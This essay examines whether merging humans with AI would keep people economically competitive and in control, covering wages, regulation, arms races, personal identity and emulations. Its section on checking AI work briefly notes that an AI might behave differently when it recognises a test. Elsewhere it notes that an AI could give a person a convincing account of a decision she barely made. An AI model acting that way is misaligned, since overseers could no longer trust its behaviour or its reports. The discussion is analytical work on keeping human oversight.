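The same example shows why the wage may fall. In an hour, the person does 10 checks, which the AI could do in 6 minutes. If AI time costs $200 an hour, nobody will pay her more than $20 an hour. If the price of AI time drops to $20 an hour, the most she can earn is $2 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in checking, and the business would still employ her, but she may not be able to live on the wage. Cheaper AI would also make many goods cheaper, though perhaps not land or energy, which data centres also need.

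Comparative advantage also assumes that her wage is the only cost of employing her. If the AI has to spend more than 6 minutes explaining an hour's work to her and correcting the result, she isn't worth employing at any wage.

The argument from trade is even less help to a merged human. The person in the example is useful because she works separately, which frees the AI to do something else. If she were merged with the AI and took part in its analyses, she would use up the time that trade is supposed to save.

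### Whether wages rise or collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled wages in "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024), where AGI means AI that can do everything people can. They treat work as many small tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over the simplest first. Automation lowers wages by leaving more people competing for the remaining tasks, but investment in machines raises wages by making the remaining human work more productive.

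The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, wages may rise forever. If the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation moves faster than investment and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

The optimistic case relies on bottlenecks, tasks that hold back everything else. Suppose a product sells for $1,000 and requires one step by an AI and one by a person. When the AI's step costs $600, at most $400 is left to pay the person. If better AI cuts that cost to $10, up to $990 is left. Better AI therefore makes the person more valuable, as long as the person's step is the scarce one and remains necessary.

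This is the best economic argument for including people, and it applies to merged humans as well as separate workers. But a company would save the same $990 by automating her step, so the more valuable she becomes, the harder companies will try to replace her. Human code review was a bottleneck at the software firm that doubled its output, so the firm had AI do more of the reviewing. Being a bottleneck protects people only if AI can't do the task or isn't legally allowed to.

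Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) examines an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Growth depends on what he calls bottleneck work, but not on supplementary work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summarised the idea as most jobs not being important enough to bother automating.

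In this model, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to reproduce her work, the same ceiling as in the example of the checks. Total output becomes the sum of what computing power and people produce. If each produces 100 units a year, labour's share of the economy is 50 percent. If computing power grows until it produces 9,900 units, people still produce 100, but their share falls to 1 percent. Restrepo finds that labour's share eventually approaches zero.

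People could therefore keep working without having much effect on the economy. In their *Discussion* of the model, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe this as decoupling growth from human labour. The result is discouraging for advocates of merging, who want people to stay at the centre of important decisions, because the model completely automates the work that matters most. However, the model assumes that AI can do everything, so it can't show whether some human tasks will turn out to be permanent bottlenecks.

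### Laws, liability and customers

A law or a customer can change the calculation by making it expensive to drop someone. A firm then removes her only when:

Value she adds + penalties and lost sales she prevents < her cost + cost of the delay

In the contract example, the firm saved $5 per contract by dropping the person after the new model arrived. Suppose the law requires a human check, the regulator catches 1 unchecked contract in 1,000, and the fine is $10,000. The expected penalty is then $10 per unchecked contract, which is more than the $5 saved, so the firm keeps the person.

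Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a rule of this kind. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. The rule hasn't taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

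Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision for most high-risk systems. Even a law that required this might keep a reviewer employed without ensuring that she contributes much, since a firm could save money by giving her 10 seconds per contract instead of several minutes.

Firms pay when something goes wrong, so liability gives them a reason to keep human oversight as long as it prevents accidents. If a company could show that its AI had fewer accidents without a human, liability would favour removing the human.

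Customers may also prefer a person even when a machine does the job equally well. Many would rather have a human nurse, teacher or priest, because the person is part of what they are paying for. Far fewer care whether a human helped design a battery or check a tax return, which is closer to the work advocates of merging have in mind.

### Why human chess survives

The best chess engines are hundreds of rating points stronger than the world champion, but people still play chess professionally and fans still watch them. The rules don't allow players to consult an engine during a game, and organisers check for cheating. Human players kept their place because tournaments exclude the engines that would beat them.

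The rule holds because fans watch a chess tournament to see how two people cope with a difficult position. Anyone who would rather see the best possible moves can watch engines instead, and the human players lose nothing if another organiser holds an engine tournament.

The rules of correspondence chess require human players but let them use engines. People still hold the titles, although they have little influence on the results.

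Most businesses can't copy the rule that saved human chess. If one drug company refuses to use autonomous AI and a rival finds better drugs with it, patients will want the rival's drugs. A limit on AI is therefore easiest to maintain when people who ignore it can't hurt those who follow it. Otherwise, the limit has to cover every serious competitor.

A national law can do this within one market. The AI Act applies to both European and foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so complying with it doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage there. It protects European firms less when they compete abroad against companies that don't have to follow it.

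Companies could also agree among themselves to keep people involved. Davidson thinks this wouldn't be especially hard, because there are only a few leading AI companies and governments can regulate them. Hendrycks agrees that coordination could prevent the competition he fears, but thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale. The number of firms that matter may also grow as AI gets cheaper, and each new one would have a reason to stay outside the agreement.

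### Rival states and armies

No government can impose a rule on its rivals. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its human oversight rules don't apply where the pressure for speed is strongest.

In a simple model of the problem, two states each decide whether to keep people in command of their weapons. The figures are one state's benefits per period, on an invented scale.

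| | Rival keeps people in command | Rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps people in command | 3 | 1 |
| Removes them | 4 | 2 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains a point by removing people, whatever its rival does, but if both remove them, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would have had if both had kept them.

Davidson points out that states face the same choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable. If one state breaks the agreement and the other responds in the next period, the first gains one point once and loses one point in every later period. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as each state values the next period at least half as much as the present one.

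This becomes harder if cheating is difficult to detect. If the rival takes five periods to notice, each state has to value the next period at least 87 percent as much as the present one. Removing a person from a weapon's chain of command may take only a software change, which a satellite can't photograph as it can a missile silo. If a state thought it could win decisively before its rival noticed, the threat of later retaliation wouldn't deter it.

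States have reasons to keep people in command. A weapon that attacks the wrong target or can't be recalled is dangerous to its owner too. Boudry and Friederich note that a military could select AI for lethality and still control which systems it builds and deploys, much as people have bred dogs for aggression while keeping control of them. An army that values reliability may therefore act more slowly than its fastest systems allow.

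The clearest agreement between rivals so far concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, according to the White House's account of their meeting. The statement included no way to verify this, but both sides have reason to keep people in control, because a mistake would be catastrophic and each side benefits if the other takes time to think. Those reasons are much weaker for drones and cyberattacks, where a delay of seconds can lose the fight and a single mistake does far less harm than a nuclear war.

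## Whether a merged human would still be in control

Advocates of merging want people to keep decision authority, or the final say, as well as stay competitive. A merged human could keep up with autonomous AI, belong to a competitive team, or have her job protected by law and still lack that authority. She could also have it without being competitive.

The owner of a shipping company wants to burn 10 percent less fuel without delivering late. She can't design a hull or plan a route, so an AI does both. But she can read the fuel bills and the customers' complaints, and if she decides speed matters more than fuel, the ships go faster. She has decision authority even though she contributes nothing to the engineering.

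A loan officer at a bank approves all 400 credit decisions that an AI makes each day, and the bank lends as profitably as any of its rivals. He has the authority to stop any loan, but he doesn't understand the model and can't tell which ones to stop. He has never rejected a decision, so if he changed his mind about who deserves a loan, the same people would still get one.

A merged human is therefore in control only to the extent that the outcome would change if she wanted something else.

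### The dilemma

If the human part of a merged human stays biological, it will be slower and less accurate than the AI, so the system will perform better by consulting the human part less. Whoever decides how often to consult it has much of the real authority. Even if the merged human decides this herself, she has a good reason to keep reducing how often her biological part is consulted, because the AI decides faster and usually better. She could end up like the loan officer through a series of sensible choices.

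Unlike an employee who loses her job, a merged human might not notice how few decisions she was making. This would be more likely if the AI also put her thoughts into words, as the model in Conduit's imagined headband would.

Some supporters of radical enhancement expect the brain to become unimportant. The inventor and transhumanist Ray Kurzweil predicted that the biological part of our intelligence would become "of increasingly little consequence" (quoted in Weir, 2024, *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*). In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers says that to match the speed and capacity of machines, we "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely".

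Upgrading or replacing the brain until it keeps up would avoid this problem, but it would then be unclear whether the original person was still deciding.

### Schneider's argument

In *The Future of the Mind*, Susan Schneider imagines someone who gets a chip to improve her working memory, gets another years later to connect her to the internet, and keeps adding more. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

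Schneider develops the problem in her book *Artificial You*, from which Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) is an excerpt. She argues that nobody can know whether an enhancement is safe without knowing what a person is. The main theories give different advice:

| Theory | What a person is | Whether she survives replacing her brain with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Her memories, beliefs and personality | Possibly, unless these change too drastically |
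| Brain-based materialism | Her body and brain | No |
| Soul theory | An immaterial mind | Only if it stays with the new hardware |
| No-self view | Nothing that lasts | There was never a self to survive |

Philosophers are far from agreeing on a theory of personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 percent favoured a psychological theory and 17 percent a biological one.

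Many transhumanists hold patternism, the psychological theory that a person is the pattern of computation in her brain. Schneider objects with a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and move him into an android. The scan works, but he is still lying in the scanner with his tumour. He and the android have the same pattern, and they can't both be Jake, so having the right pattern isn't enough to be Jake. Patternists could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. This would make the man in the scanner the real Jake, but it would also mean nobody survives by being scanned.

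Merging would probably be more gradual than this. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge, on sale in 2045, that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If brain-based materialism is true, the customer dies at some point during those years, when too little of her brain is left. Nobody could find out by asking, because a successor with her memories would also believe she was the customer.

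Turner and Schneider recommend using AI to supplement healthy brain tissue without replacing it. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to survive, but it keeps the slower biological tissue that the upgrade was supposed to fix.

### Replacing the brain gradually

Chalmers gives the main argument that a person could survive the change. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of his biological brain is left. It is natural to think that Dave survives the first month, and that the person at the end of each later month is the same person who began it. If so, the person who remains after 100 months is Dave.

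Someone who rejects this conclusion could claim that one particular step kills the person, but each step could replace as little as a single neuron. They could also claim that the person survives to a smaller and smaller degree. Chalmers replies that the brain replaces its own matter over the years, and we don't usually think this slowly kills us. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but less sure about an instant scan that destroys the brain.

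Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends treating gradual replacement of the brain differently from copying it. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene had argued that the speed of replacement can't matter. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and one could increase the rate until the whole brain changed at once, with no obvious point at which the person would stop surviving. Weber answers that a tree survives losing its leaves and growing new ones, but wouldn't survive having all its cells replaced in an instant. When the change is slow, the tree's earlier state does much more to cause its later state. If people persist in the same way, gradual replacement may be safe even though copying is not.

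Chalmers's argument is a good defence of survival, but it doesn't show that the person could compete. It relies on circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, so Dave's judgement would be no better afterwards. He would also need upgrades to keep up with AI. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives these too, if they are gradual and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last.

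But small changes add up. If each of 100 upgrades preserved 99 percent of the original values and habits of judgement that Dave still had, he would end up with about 37 percent of the originals (0.99^100).

A merged human could also survive without staying in control. A woman of 50 is the same person she was at 8, but the goals she had at 8 no longer direct her life. If upgrades changed a merged human as much as growing up does, she might survive but stop acting on the goals she has today. Most of us accept this when we grow up, partly because we change through our own experience, but we might feel differently if a company designed the changes.

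Weir doubts that Chalmers's argument works, and raises a different problem, based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. If half of someone's brain were replaced with powerful silicon circuits, would she be the person who wakes up? On Parfit's view, that depends partly on how much continuity we choose to require, so there may be no definite answer. If there isn't, there is also no definite answer to whether she is still in control.

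Parfit concluded that survival itself doesn't matter, but that it is reasonable to care somewhat about whether a future person remembers your life and carries out your plans. If an advocate of merging accepts this and wants only for her plans to be carried out, a reliable AI could do that without replacing any of her brain.

### When the AI counts as part of her

An advocate might say that a merged human's AI is part of her, so its decisions are hers. Turner and Schneider consider a similar claim about an Alzheimer's patient who relies on a device to remember things. She depends on the device if it is an external tool, but if it is part of her mind, it arguably makes her more autonomous.

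A merged human would plausibly still be in control with a device that stores memories, because it helps her act on what she already wants. But with an AI that chooses between plans, calling it part of her wouldn't give her brain the power to overrule it, just as she doesn't decide what her liver does even though it is part of her.

Turner and Schneider also discuss devices that record someone's life and arrange the recordings into a story. Some philosophers think that people partly create themselves through the stories they tell about their lives. If so, a device that writes the story might weaken the self it was meant to support. A merged human's AI could similarly give her a convincing account of why she made a decision that she had barely taken part in.

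A company or government might be in control, rather than the human or the AI. In the cyberpunk fiction that Turner and Schneider cite, companies and governments hack people's thoughts or cut off access to their implants. A company that could switch off half of someone's thinking would have great power over her, even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

### Whole-brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a copy of a brain that runs as software. To make one, scientists might freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. Emulation is the most extreme form of merging because no biology remains to slow the person down. At 1,000 times normal speed, 6 minutes of human thought would take 0.36 seconds.

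In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered what might happen if brain emulation arrived before human-level AI. He thought emulations would be productive workers because no other software could do their work. Implants and other add-ons would achieve much less without a human mind, so the human part would remain valuable.

Brain emulation now looks unlikely to arrive before fully autonomous AI. AI agents already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person days, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If AI comes first, an emulation will have to compete with it for computing power. Hanson assumed for illustration that running a brain at normal speed takes 10¹⁵ instructions per second. The version he imagined running 260 times faster would then need 2.6 × 10¹⁷. An employer would hire that emulation only if an AI couldn't make better use of the same computers.

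Nick Bostrom thinks machines have far greater potential for intelligence than brains do. This is a reason to expect emulations to outperform biological people, but it may favour other AI systems even more, because an emulation starts with the design of a human brain, while engineers can build other systems using any design that works.

Even if emulations won, most of them might have little control over their lives. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who will let others copy her as long as each copy earns enough to find life worth living. Employers could keep paying for copies until wages fell almost to that minimum. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and her copies would make up much of the profession.

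Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* describes a society of this kind. Most emulations work most of the time and earn little more than they need to survive, and most are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins. Human minds do the work in this society, but a copy that exists for only an hour has very little say in how it is run.

Emulations might not stay very human either. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, artificial minds may eventually outsource much of their thinking and become less distinct as individuals. They might even stop being conscious, if consciousness didn't help them earn a living. An emulated accountant who rented better modules for arithmetic, then memory, then judgement would face the same dilemma as a person with implants.

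### Leaving people to set the goals

Advocates could drop the claim that people must be good at the work. An AI may know much better than a town's residents how to build a bridge, but that doesn't give it more right than they have to decide whether to build one. People could supply the goals and values and leave everything else to machines. Licklider proposed a similar division of labour in 1960.

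This is a strong defence because it doesn't depend on people outperforming AI. The residents are the main source of information about what they want, and an AI has to learn it from them. Setting goals also takes little time, so a person's low bandwidth hardly matters.

But it is a defence of human authority rather than of merging. The owner needs a reliable AI and a legal right to direct it, and she can instruct it through a keyboard. An implant might help the AI understand what she meant, but it wouldn't make the AI obey her.

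Broad goals also leave many value judgements to whoever carries them out. If a hospital's director tells an AI to save as many lives as possible, it has to decide how to weigh a child against three elderly patients, or a certain death now against a probable one next year. She may not have an opinion until she sees the case. Asking her about every such choice would slow the AI down, but if it predicts her answers instead, she keeps control only as long as she can find out what it assumed and correct it.

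A merged human's goals could also come to reflect the AI's. She would learn about the world largely through the AI and choose from options it had prepared. This can also happen to someone who uses an AI on a screen, but that person can turn off the screen and talk to somebody else. An implant that shaped her attention or memory would make it harder for her to tell which wishes were her own.

### Goals that cost performance

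People who spend money on human goals can fall behind competitors even when their AIs serve those goals faithfully. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and equally good AIs, which earn a 20 percent return on that wealth each year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a quarter of her earnings on a nature reserve, so her wealth grows by 15 percent a year. After 50 years, her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

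She is also more than 1,000 times richer than when she started. Whether she has lost anything important depends on what she wants. Her rival's wealth needn't affect her reserve if she already owns the land for it, but her goal becomes much harder to achieve if they are bidding for the same land or he can use his wealth to change the law.

A patient owner could avoid the penalty by reinvesting everything now and building the reserve later. This works only for goals that can wait, which rules out goals like spending time with her children while they are young or keeping a species from going extinct this decade.

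Hanson expected selection to affect values as well as wealth. Emulations that wanted many copies of themselves would become more common, and eventually most would value life even when it was hard or short. People might therefore keep setting the goals, while competition favoured those whose goals put them at the least disadvantage. A legal limit could protect people with other goals, as it can protect jobs, but only if it covered their main competitors.

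### Checking work beyond her understanding

A person who sets goals also needs to know whether the AI is pursuing them. She can sometimes check work that she couldn't do herself. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, the shipping owner can use a fuel bill to check a ship's efficiency without understanding hull design.

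Other work is harder to check. A new drug may cause harm that appears only after 20 years, and a program may work perfectly until somebody exploits a hidden weakness. By the time the owner sees the harm, it could be too late to stop it.

A merged human could ask a second AI to check the first, and test the checker by planting errors in the work. If it finds 95 of 100 planted errors, she has good evidence that it catches most errors of that kind. But people can plant only errors they understand well enough to invent. She also can't tell from this test whether an AI behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether both AIs have the same fault.

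Merging would help a human stay in control if it gave her a real understanding of the AI's work. But it could give her only the feeling of understanding, as when a clear explanation persuades someone of something false. To tell the difference, she would need a way to check the AI that didn't depend on the AI. Her biological brain provides some independence but may not be good enough at the work, and upgrading it may remove that independence.

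### Enhanced people as a temporary help

Merging might still serve a more modest aim, such as helping researchers work out how to make AI safe before anyone builds an autonomous AI that people can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that they hope smarter people could help humanity "find a way out of this mess".

This plan requires augmentation but not synergy with a superhuman AI. The researchers would only have to do better than researchers can today, and do so in time. Even a temporary advantage could be valuable, because a solution would remain useful after its inventors had fallen behind.

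Timing is the main difficulty. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before Neuralink's 2030 target for putting implants in healthy people. Either company could miss its date, and Neuralink's current devices wouldn't make anyone a better researcher. Genetic enhancement would probably take longer, since a child born with improved genes would need about two decades to become a scientist.

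Smarter people could also speed up the development of dangerous AI, since the abilities that help make AI safe also help build it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard human enhancement as a substitute for the halt to AI development they want.

### Merging under a limit on autonomous AI

Merged humans could also have a lasting role if governments limited autonomous AI. To see how much the implant would contribute, suppose an AI working alone produces 100 units an hour, a merged human 60, and a person using the same AI through a screen 50. These figures are invented. A firm that wants the most output would choose as follows:

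| | No limit | Autonomous AI banned |
|---|---|---|
| No implants | AI alone, 100 | Person with a screen, 50 |
| Implants available | AI alone, 100 | Merged human, 60 |

The firm uses the AI alone unless the ban requires a person, whether or not implants exist. The protection from autonomous AI therefore comes entirely from the ban. The implant determines which person gets the job, and may put pressure on workers who don't want surgery.

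Implants could make the limit easier to maintain, though, by reducing the reward for breaking it. In this example, a firm that breaks the ban gains 50 units an hour if its rivals use screens, but only 40 if they use merged humans. The reward will grow again if autonomous AI keeps improving and people don't.

The law would also need to specify how much a human must contribute. Otherwise a firm could connect an idle person to an autonomous AI and call the result a merged human. An inspector can find out how long a reviewer spent reading a file, but would find it much harder to tell whether a decision began in someone's brain or in her implant.

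Gradual replacement makes the rule even harder to write. If the law counts someone as human after she has replaced 1 percent of her brain, lawmakers must decide whether she still counts at 50 percent, or as an emulation. A strict rule might deny legal rights to someone who had survived the change, while a lenient one might grant them to software that had kept little of the original person. Hanson thought people would do better to accept emulations, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them, but he was writing about a world without human-level AI.
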